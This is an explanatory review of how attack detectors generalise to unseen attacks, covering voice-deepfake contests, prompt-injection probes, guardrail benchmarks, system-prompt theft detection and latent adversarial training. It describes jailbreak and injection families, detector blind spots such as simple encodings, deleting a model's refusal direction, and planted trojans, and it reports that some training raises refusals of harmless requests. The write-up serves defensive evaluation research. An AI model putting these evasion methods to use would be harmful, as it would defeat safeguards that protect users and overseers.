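The hardest attack in the open condition was A28, a ready-made version of the public synthesizer YourTTS. The development data included another YourTTS attack, A14, which used a different component to capture the speaker's voice. The AASIST baseline had an equal error rate of 1.18% on A14 and 23.17% on A28, even when the organizers excluded compressed recordings. The two versions of YourTTS therefore behaved like different families of attack, unlike the four differently named algorithms that had behaved like one family in 2015.

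Genuine speech can also be unfamiliar to a detector. The organizers passed some test recordings, both genuine and fake, through Encodec, a neural network that compresses audio. Encodec leaves traces similar to a vocoder's, so a detector that looks for those traces may reject a real caller. Recordings compressed with Encodec were among the hardest in the test. This problem raises the false positive rate, so an evaluator who withholds only attacks would miss it.

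Teams also received some feedback from the test itself. CodaLab's *ASVspoof 5* competition page lists a practice phase of more than five weeks in 2024, with up to four scored submissions a day on part of the test data. Each team could then make one final submission. According to CodaLab, the organizers scored it on the remaining recordings, but Wang, Delgado and colleagues write in *ASVspoof 5* (2024) that the organizers used the whole test set. If so, the final scores include recordings on which teams had already compared versions of their detectors.

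### Leading detectors on other datasets

After the contest, the organizers asked the teams behind the five best open-condition detectors to run them on five other collections of speech, and four teams agreed. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. Four came from earlier ASVspoof contests. The fifth, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, gathered from social networks and video sites. The table gives equal error rates.

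| Detector | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019, synthesis and conversion | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
| T27 | 3.30% | 10.40% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

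Of the 20 error rates on other collections, 19 are above 10%. The exception is T43 on In-the-Wild, but T43 also has the two highest error rates in the table. No detector was consistently better than the others, so a buyer could not have used the contest's ranking to choose the most robust one.

Newer detectors had error rates of 10–12% even on the fakes from 2015, which all came from software about ten years old. The winner of the 2015 contest had averaged 1.2% on its test, after training on half of the algorithms used to make the test's fakes. The newer detectors did worse despite being built on far larger models because, as Wang and colleagues conclude, current detectors fit the characteristics of particular datasets too closely.

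The check does not show how much of the increase came from unfamiliar synthesizers, because the speakers, microphones, rooms and compression also changed, for both genuine and fake speech. Detectors can also pick up accidental differences between genuine and fake recordings, as detectors of malicious text can with their own data. While preparing ASVspoof 5, the organizers found that two of the synthesizers always set the loudest point of a recording to the same level, which does not happen in genuine speech. They evened out loudness, silences and length in the development and test data, but left the training data unchanged to encourage entrants to look for better cues.

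Adding more varied training data did not always reduce errors. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on different combinations of contest data and tested it on 14 collections. Its equal error rate across all 14 combined was 15.20% after training on ASVspoof 5 alone and 12.65% after adding the 2015 data. Adding the 2019 data as well raised it to 14.09%.

### A threshold fixed before the test

The evaluators set the thresholds for all the equal error rates above after the test, whereas a bank has to choose one threshold in advance and use it for every call. The 2015 contest also used a separate threshold for each attack. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the results with a single threshold for all ten attacks, the entries' equal error rates rose by 65% on average.

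ASVspoof 5 therefore replaced the equal error rate with a measure of cost. The organizers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. Out of 1,000 calls, 950 would then be genuine and 50 fake. Rejecting all the genuine callers would cost 950 units, and accepting all the fakes would cost 500. Dividing by 500 gives the formula:

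cost = 1.9 × false positive rate + attack success rate

A detector that rejects 2% of genuine callers and accepts 6% of fakes has a cost of 1.9 × 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.098. Accepting every call has a cost of 1, so a detector with that cost is no better than having none.

The contest calculated this cost in two ways. The minimum cost, minDCF, uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost, which can be found only with the correct answers. The actual cost, actDCF, uses a threshold fixed in advance. That threshold assumes that each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if genuine than if fake. Given the contest's costs, the detector should accept a recording when its score is above −log(1.9), or about −0.64.

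| Entry | Rank by minDCF | minDCF | actDCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45, open condition | 1 | 0.0750 | 1.0000 |
| T27, open condition | 3 | 0.0937 | 0.1375 |
| T32, closed condition | 1 | 0.2436 | 0.9956 |
| T24, closed condition | 3 | 0.2975 | 0.2976 |

T45 won the open condition on minimum cost. However, its scores ran from 0 to 1, like probabilities, so it accepted every recording in the test, genuine or fake, at the fixed threshold of −0.64. This was a common problem, since 14 of the 34 results listed for the open condition have an actual cost of exactly 1. On actual cost, T27 would have won the open condition and T24 the closed one.

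Wang and colleagues repaired the fault simply by converting each of T45's scores, y, to log(y / (1 − y)), which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.2 into about −1.39. With the new scores, the threshold of −0.64 corresponds to an original score of about 0.34, so the detector can reject fakes. The conversion greatly reduced T45's cost at thresholds fixed in advance. It left the minimum cost unchanged because it keeps the recordings in the same order.

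T45's designers broke no rules. The organizers encouraged entrants to submit log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and they ranked entries by minimum cost. The result still shows the risk of buying a detector because of its ranking. T45 separated real from fake speech better than any other entry, but it would have stopped no fraud at the specified threshold.

T24's result is more encouraging, because its actual cost was almost identical to its minimum cost even though none of the test attacks had appeared in its training data. A threshold fixed in advance can therefore work on withheld attacks from the same contest. It is unknown whether such a threshold would also work on other collections, because the check on the four leading detectors reported only equal error rates. With a threshold carried over from ASVspoof 5, at least one of the two kinds of error on each collection would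 have been at least as high as the table shows.

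## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they never saw

Like voice-fraud detectors, detectors of attacks on chatbots do well on the datasets their designers used and worse on others. Most look for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction an attacker plants in text the model will process, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something its user never asked for. Developers train these detectors on public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, then usually test them on other prompts from the same datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead withheld whole datasets from training, and the detectors did much worse on them.

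### How a linear probe works

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, studied detectors called linear probes. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in layers, representing each token at each layer as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main model, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Fomin ran every prompt through the model and saved the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message, where they can reflect the whole prompt.

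The probe multiplies each activation (h) by a weight (w), adds the results and a constant (b), and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.5. The sum would be 0.6 and the score about 0.65, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the prompt. Training finds the weights that best separate attacks from harmless prompts and leaves the language model unchanged.

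Probes are popular because they need very little extra computation once the model has computed its activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe on all 46 layers of a large model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models rarely give.

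### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include plain requests for harmful information, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary questions and emails. Two of the password datasets gave the model identical instructions, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 datasets for the test:

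1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Use that probe to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been set aside once.
5. Pool the scores and calculate the AUC.

Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The test prompts are new to the probe, but they come from datasets it was trained on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

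Some of the drop may come from the pooling, because 17 separately trained probes need not put their scores on the same scale. The accuracies on individual datasets avoid that problem. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same dataset with one that had not. (The two columns use different samples of prompts from each dataset.)

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset included in training | Accuracy, dataset withheld |
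|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row would worry an operator most. All the Enron emails are harmless, so the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

The cross-validation scores did not predict these losses, since they exceeded 0.99 for every model. Results on one model also did not carry over to another. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, was withheld, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. In the four-model comparison, even the withheld scores may be slightly high, because Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on withheld datasets.

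### How a probe can recognize a dataset

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe that identifies which of these datasets a prompt comes from can therefore classify it correctly without detecting an attack. For example, all the prompts in LLMail are malicious emails laid out with a subject and a body, while all the Enron emails are harmless. When Enron is withheld, most of the emails left in the training data are malicious, which may explain why the probe then flagged so many ordinary ones.

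To test how recognizable the datasets are, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept, such as role-play or text in a foreign language. With the original activations as input, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time.

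This shows that a probe could use dataset identity, not that it does. Fomin therefore measured how much the weight of each feature depends on any single dataset. The retention of feature j is

retention = the lowest value of (weight of j with one dataset withheld) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and its lowest weight with any one dataset withheld is 1.8, its retention is 0.9. If withholding one dataset cuts the weight to 0.1, retention is 0.05, and nearly all of the feature's influence depended on that dataset. Fomin called features with retention below 0.5 shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, the share would fall to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rise to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

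Six of the 14 features on Llama looked like real signs of an attack rather than markers of a dataset, because they were active far more often on attacks than on harmless prompts. But one of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin withheld the Jayavibhav dataset.

The evidence that shortcuts cause the gap is mixed, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The gap also persists among datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts, where recognizing the dataset does not reveal whether a prompt is an attack. On five such datasets, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the dataset was withheld from training. Some of that drop may come from disagreement over what counts as an attack, since the compilers of each dataset applied their own labels.

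Fomin tried seven remedies. The table shows how each changed the overall result on withheld datasets, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalizing information that reveals the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets moderately more weight | −0.5 |
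| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

The most revealing failure came from deleting the 16 directions that distinguish datasets, which raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that distinguish datasets evidently also carry information about the attacks. This is unsurprising when a dataset contains only one kind of attack in one format, because nothing in the training data shows whether the attack or the format matters. Reweighting the existing data did not help, but more varied data might.

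### Withholding a category

An evaluator can also withhold a whole attack category, such as jailbreaks or injections. When Fomin removed every dataset in a category at once, overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when one dataset at a time was removed. The largest drop was on plain harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%. Those requests come from two similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, so training on one had helped the probe with the other. Accuracy fell by only one point on jailbreaks and by less than one on injections, so training on other datasets of the same kind of attack had apparently helped the probe little with the withheld one.

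Many evaluators use a weaker test, in which they withhold one type of attack but keep the dataset it came from. If three types of injection in a dataset all appear at the end of the same template, and the harmless prompts have no such ending, a probe trained on two of the types can catch the third through the same shortcut, by recognizing the ending. According to Fomin, this problem affects TaskTracker, an earlier probe-based detector whose designers withheld attack types but trained and tested within the same datasets.

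Training and test data can share material in other ways. In one experiment, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) withheld each of ten jailbreak methods in turn, but every method started from AdvBench requests and targeted the same model, so a detector could do well by recognizing the requests. Datasets with different names may also overlap. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests its detector on 100 jailbreaks from the same public collection that supplied the jailbreaks in its training dataset. Evaluators therefore have to justify how they separate datasets, just as they do with attack families. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the remaining ones were built in the same way.

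*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a dataset designed to avoid such shortcuts. Harmful and harmless instructions both appear inside and after a quoted document, and harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A rule using only the instruction's position was right 54.4% of the time, barely better than chance. A small language model trained as a detector scored 100% on a random tenth of the training data, but 75.5% on a test set that included three attack types absent from training. Labeling every prompt in that test set an attack would have scored 66%.

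Most of the errors came from attacks in disguised text, such as encoded or reversed words, of which the detector caught only 18.2%. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%, so the low score reflected a lack of exposure to these attacks. This kind of repair works only after an attack appears, because a designer cannot collect examples of an attack that nobody has thought of. Although its training data was carefully designed, the detector also found fewer than half the injections in the public Deepset dataset.

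Developers of commercial detectors have also begun testing them on datasets left out of training. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) include this test among the checks in *Gate AI*, which scores their detector on 16 public benchmarks with a single threshold. They used ordinary cross-validation to choose that threshold and calculate the main results, so the scores on left-out datasets are the ones worth a buyer's attention first.

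### New prompts for public guardrails

An outside evaluator who doesn't know what a detector was trained on can write new prompts to test it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guardrails, language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts gave a harmful request a business, research or social pretext. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's vendor database.

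Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8.2 points either way, so Granite's 6.5-point drop could be due to chance, but Qwen3Guard's 57.2-point drop is too large to be.

The two sets' different shares of harmless prompts also distort the comparison. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so a guardrail that approves nearly everything scores higher on the public set regardless of the attacks in it. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 26.2 points lower on the new prompts, but Young's totals imply that it caught 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so it may have done no worse on the new attacks. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's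 detection rate still fell sharply, from about 90% of harmful prompts to between 29% and 36%.

Young suggests that some guardrails may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, and a guardrail might have struggled with their professional pretexts even if they had been public for years. Young also warns that the new prompts may favor styles of attack that their author expected to succeed. The margin of error does not account for this bias, because it covers only the chance variation from drawing 145 prompts of this kind. The test is good evidence that a guardrail can score high on a benchmark and still have a serious weakness, but it does not estimate how often future attacks will succeed.

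### The BELLS benchmark

An independent group can reduce these problems by maintaining a test that developers cannot see. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for detectors that check the inputs and outputs of language models. The plan included small tests on newly discovered kinds of failure, to stand in for problems that a detector's developers had not considered. The paper suggested keeping some of these tests private and having third parties run them.

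Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, built a dataset for testing detectors of harmful prompts and did not publish all of it. It has 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions in three families. One family alters the text, for example by encoding it, another puts the request in a story or role-play, and the third uses a language model to refine the request repeatedly. The researchers tested five specialized detectors on the dataset and also asked general-purpose language models whether each prompt was harmful.

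LLM Guard, one of the specialized detectors, caught about 80% of the harmful jailbreak prompts but almost none of the harmful questions asked plainly. (The main results table appears to have these two columns swapped, judging by the paper's breakdown by type of harm.) The 80% also hides a large difference between families. The score gives weights of 0.699 to stories and role-play, 0.110 to model-refined prompts and 0.192 to altered text. A detector that caught everything in the first two families and nothing in the third would score

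0.699 + 0.110 = 0.809

or 81%. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the work, the researchers report that LLM Guard did well on sophisticated jailbreaks and caught 0% of some simple encodings. They also found that specialized detectors flagged jailbreak templates even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe. Such detectors had learned the wrapping.

General-purpose models did better overall. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain and jailbreak prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers had used it to help label the data. Its training data is unknown, so the result does not show that GPT-4 can detect attacks that were not in that data.

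The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), partly revised this conclusion. It tested 33 systems and found that specialized detectors matched the best general-purpose models on plain harmful content. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models still balanced detection and false alarms better. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in jailbreak form. Without those harmless requests in the test, it would have looked like the best detector.

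In the first trial of BELLS-O, a small model from the company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. The researchers had generated some of the harmful prompts with another Mistral model, and they suspected that the small model was recognizing the other model's style. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase those 380 prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Even a test that is new to a detector's designers can therefore contain clues that favor one detector.

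### Four ways to steal a system prompt

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tests AdvGuard, a detector of system-prompt theft, in four rounds, each with a different attack family withheld. AdvGuard detected 99.98% of attacks overall, missing about one PLeak attack in 1,000 and none from the other three families.

The four families generate queries in different ways. One uses iterative paraphrasing, and PLeak optimizes queries on stand-in models. LeakAgent trains a language model by rewarding it for extracting secrets, while PromptFuzz repeatedly mutates existing prompts. But all four send many related queries, which AdvGuard is designed to detect. It links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session and classifies the resulting network. The classifier receives the strengths and arrangement of the links, but not the words. So, like the four voice-conversion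 algorithms that shared a vocoder in 2015, tools that write very different queries can produce similar inputs for the classifier.

The researchers divided the harmless prompts into separate training and test sets but drew both from the same sources, so the test prompts were not new to the detector in the same sense as the attacks. AdvGuard raised no false alarms on roughly 1,000 harmless networks in each round, which is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.3% on similar traffic. The rate could differ for another group of users, such as editors who keep rewording the same request.

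The full AdvGuard system did less well in more realistic conditions. When the researchers mixed attacks from the four families with harmless queries, it caught 91% to 100% of the attacks, with false positive rates of up to 3.4%. The near-perfect result came from an easier task, in which the classifier sorted ready-made networks, half of which were attacks.

The withheld-family result suggests that AdvGuard would probably catch a fifth tool that sends many similar queries in one session. It is weak evidence about whether AdvGuard would catch an attack that succeeds in a single query or uses queries that barely resemble one another. The researchers acknowledge that very short sessions and highly varied wording could evade the network analysis, and they exclude attackers who divide their queries among several accounts. A harder test would withhold attacks that leave a different pattern of links,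 rather than attacks from a different tool.

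## Training against disturbed internal states instead of known attacks

Detectors of faked voices and malicious prompts learn from examples of attacks and often miss attacks that differ from them. Latent adversarial training needs no such examples. It disturbs a model's activations, the numbers that represent an input inside the network, and trains the model to behave well anyway.

The argument for this method is that many different inputs cause harm through similar activations. Nobody can search all possible prompts, since there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. But the deeper layers of a network represent the concepts in a prompt more than its exact wording. A role-play story and a string of gibberish may both get a chatbot to answer a forbidden request by weakening the same internal sign that the request is harmful. Training the chatbot to refuse even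 when that sign is weak would then protect it against both prompts, and perhaps against others that nobody has written yet.

There is some evidence for this idea. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, report that attacks on language models share one mechanism. The attacks remove a particular direction in the activations, called the refusal feature. (A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations, like the sum that a linear probe computes.)

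### The training objective

Divide a network at one of its layers. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second part, g, turns the activations into an output. The loss, L, measures how far that output is from the correct one, y. Ordinary adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y)

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ is a change to the input no larger than a limit ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the designer's adjustment of the weights. Latent adversarial training moves the change from the input to the activations:

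min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Suppose a chatbot has only two activations at the chosen layer and refuses a request when the first is larger than the second. A harmful request produces 2 and 1, so the chatbot refuses. Under an L2 limit of 1, the most damaging disturbance lowers the first to 1.29 and raises the second to 1.71, so the chatbot complies. Training then adjusts the weights until the chatbot refuses despite any disturbance within that limit. If training succeeds, rewording the request won't make the chatbot comply unless it moves the activations farther than the limit.

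Casper and colleagues, who tested the method in 2024, used disturbed activations to represent the effects of unknown inputs, although some disturbed states could not result from any input. They did not assume that a real attacker could alter activations.

The designer also has to choose which layer to disturb. Casper and colleagues disturbed an image classifier just after its convolutional layers, near the end of the network, but disturbed language models early, at layer 3 of 24 in one and layer 4 of 32 in another. They chose these layers by comparing how well the models performed on ordinary and attacked inputs when different layers were disturbed. For the text classifier, they report this comparison on the same human-written attacks as the main test. Those attacks were not used in training but apparently were used in tuning, so they were not fully withheld.

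### Tests on withheld attacks and trojans

Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model. A trojan is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong output, such as a patch in a photograph that makes a classifier give a particular false label. They then trained each model further on clean data, without using the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random disturbances of the activations. In the language models, ordinary adversarial training altered the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount.

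For each method, they trained versions with different disturbance limits and saved them at several points. They plotted each version's performance on clean data against that on attacks, and drew a frontier through the versions that no other version beat on both. A larger area under the frontier means better trade-offs. The percentages below show how much more latent adversarial training increased that area than ordinary adversarial training did.

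| Task | Withheld attacks or unwanted text | Trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 68% more | 68% more for patches, 1.5% more for natural features |
| Text classification | 1.1% more | 1.0% more |
| Text generation, Anthropic data | No clear difference | Latent training better |
| Text generation, BeaverTails data | Latent training better | Ordinary training better |

The image classifier was a ResNet-50, and the withheld attacks were 18 distortions from the collection behind ImageNet-UA. Latent training produced every version on the frontier. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the classifier worse on the withheld distortions. Latent training had almost no advantage for trojans triggered by natural features, which are things already present in some photographs.

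The text classifier had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. The withheld attacks were passages people had written to fool such a classifier. Latent training helped mainly in versions that balanced accuracy on clean and attacked passages.

For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then tried to make it forget the undesirable ones by training it only on desirable text. The model also had eight trojans, each linking a keyword to a nonsensical sentence. The method that removed these trojans better on one dataset removed them worse on the other, so a designer could not have known in advance which would work better. All three methods strengthened the trojans at some settings.

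These comparisons also depend on choosing the best versions after seeing the test results, which a designer facing unknown attacks cannot do. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent training is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and takes more effort to configure. The results depend on which layer is disturbed, and there is no principled way to choose the size of the disturbance. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

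### Later versions of the method

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) extended the method to jailbreaks with a targeted attacker, which searches for disturbances that produce a specific harmful answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective for each example as

min over θ of max over δ of [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)]

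where y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The attacker makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and the designer's training does the reverse. The designer no longer needs to know the jailbreak prompt but does need examples of the harm.

Targeted training makes chatbots refuse harmless requests more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Targeted training raised the refusal rate from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The models' average scores on three general tests fell by 2.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) instead applies latent training to character traits, with no examples of harm, and reports comparable robustness from a thousandth as many samples.

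In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied what the original, untargeted method does inside Llama-2-7b-chat. They found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for 100 harmless instructions from those for 100 harmful ones. They then deleted that direction from the model's activations and sent the model 520 harmful requests.

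| Training | Requests refused after deletion |
|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% |

The gap between latent and standard training could be due to chance, but the gap between latent and embedding training is too large for that. After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% after standard training. Abbas and colleagues had expected the opposite, that latent training would spread refusal over more directions. Deleting the latent-trained model's refusal direction also did the most damage in all three models. The latent-trained model was slightly more resistant to deleting directions taken from the other models, although Abbas and colleagues do not consider that result definitive. Deleting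 a direction requires access to the model's internals, so this weakness matters most for models with public weights. The study covers only one base model.

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, uses simulated activations to train a separate steering mechanism. The method starts with the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses. Without using examples of jailbreaks, it searches for changes to these activations that strongly alter the model's behavior, and treats the results as simulated jailbroken states. The steering mechanism learns to push those states back toward refusal while leaving the activations of harmless requests alone. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three language models and six jailbreak families.

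As training went on, the simulated states also covered more of the activations that real jailbreaks produce, which is direct evidence for the idea behind the method. However, all six jailbreak families were already well known.

Chen and colleagues use a similar search to train the model itself. At layer 10 they add 64 disturbances, each chosen to change the activations at layer 20 strongly, and in mostly different ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests under all of them. The jailbreaks were again absent from training, but the researchers also report how jailbreak scores on Qwen vary with the method's settings, and their main Qwen experiment uses settings that did well in that comparison. The test attacks may therefore have influenced the choice of settings.

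### Tampering as a stand-in for unseen prompts

Evaluators can also test a finished model by altering its activations or weights, which is called tampering. If they cannot produce harmful behavior even this way, a user who can only write prompts will probably fail too. Tampering is also a threat when a company publishes a model's weights, and *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks for measuring that threat.

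*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tampering predicts the success of prompts that a defense has not been trained on. The researchers used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight unlearning methods. Unlearning tries to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, in this case biology that could be misused. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version, then measured the rise in its accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions. The tampering attacks altered embeddings or activations, deleted the least important weights (pruning), or briefly trained the model on biology papers or harmless text.

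On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of training on biology papers recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. In a stricter test, staff of the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that they kept secret from the other authors. Tampering did at least as well as this attack on 60 versions. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all the versions are successive stages of eight training runs on the same original model.

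Tampering results also greatly overstated the danger from prompts. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%. In the best version from each method, prompt attacks raised accuracy to between 27% and 39%. Tampering raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, and to 36% for the eighth, whose model often struggled to write fluently. Among the other seven, RMU held up best under tampering but was the third weakest of all eight against prompts. An evaluator who used tampering alone to choose between these methods could therefore pick one that is relatively weak against prompts.

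Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not help. With RMU alone, the best prompt attack raised accuracy from 26% to 34%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 57%. With latent adversarial training added, accuracy started at 32% and rose to 39% under the best prompt attack and 64% under the best tampering attack.

Some tampering attacks nevertheless helped predict which versions were more vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the worst prompt result, the correlation was 0.83 if the four included tampering and 0.77 if they did not. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of average prompt results. Predictions of the secret attack's success were weaker, but the results of pruning and of training on harmless text still correlated with it. On a different biology test from the UK institute, only these two kinds of tampering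 added much information, so results on one task may be of little use in predicting results on another.

The evidence for jailbreaks is even weaker. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks on nine models, but nine is too few to settle the matter. Tampering with a model by training it on harmful answers succeeded more often than the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. It generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Success rates for tampering and Cascade were correlated, however. A model that withstands a few tampering attacks may still fail against prompts, because a few tampering attacks do not try every possible change to the model.

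### Failures that the disturbances do not reach

Latent training protects a model only against internal states close to those it encountered in training. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) reports a type of prompt that reaches other harmful states. Its table of attack success rates for Llama-3-8B includes a version of the model that received targeted latent training.

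| Attack | Original model | After latent training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings of characters (GCG) | 39% | 9% |
| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 30% | 15% |
| Many random variations (Best-of-N) | 99% | 0% |
| Repeated plain requests | 33% | 1% |
| Natural prompts generated to fit a harmful answer (Inpainting) | 98% | 94% |

An evaluator who had tried only the first four attacks would have concluded that the defense worked well. Hu and colleagues explain the failure by noting that adversarial training finds the worst disturbance around each training prompt, but those prompts cover only a small part of natural language. An ordinary request in the past tense, for example, may produce activations outside the areas the training covered.

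To test this explanation, they trained the model on 1,600 generated prompts as well as on disturbances of the embeddings. Inpainting then succeeded 32% of the time. When they trained on the prompts alone, Inpainting succeeded 23% of the time but Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time, so the two parts of the training protect against different attacks. The training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the Inpainting attack, so Inpainting was no longer a withheld family for these models.

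A jailbreak called CodeChameleon, which hides a request in a coding task, casts doubt on whether all attacks share one mechanism. The table lists an automated grader's harmfulness scores for the models' answers, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | Targeted latent training | Refusal-feature training | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
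| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 8.9 |

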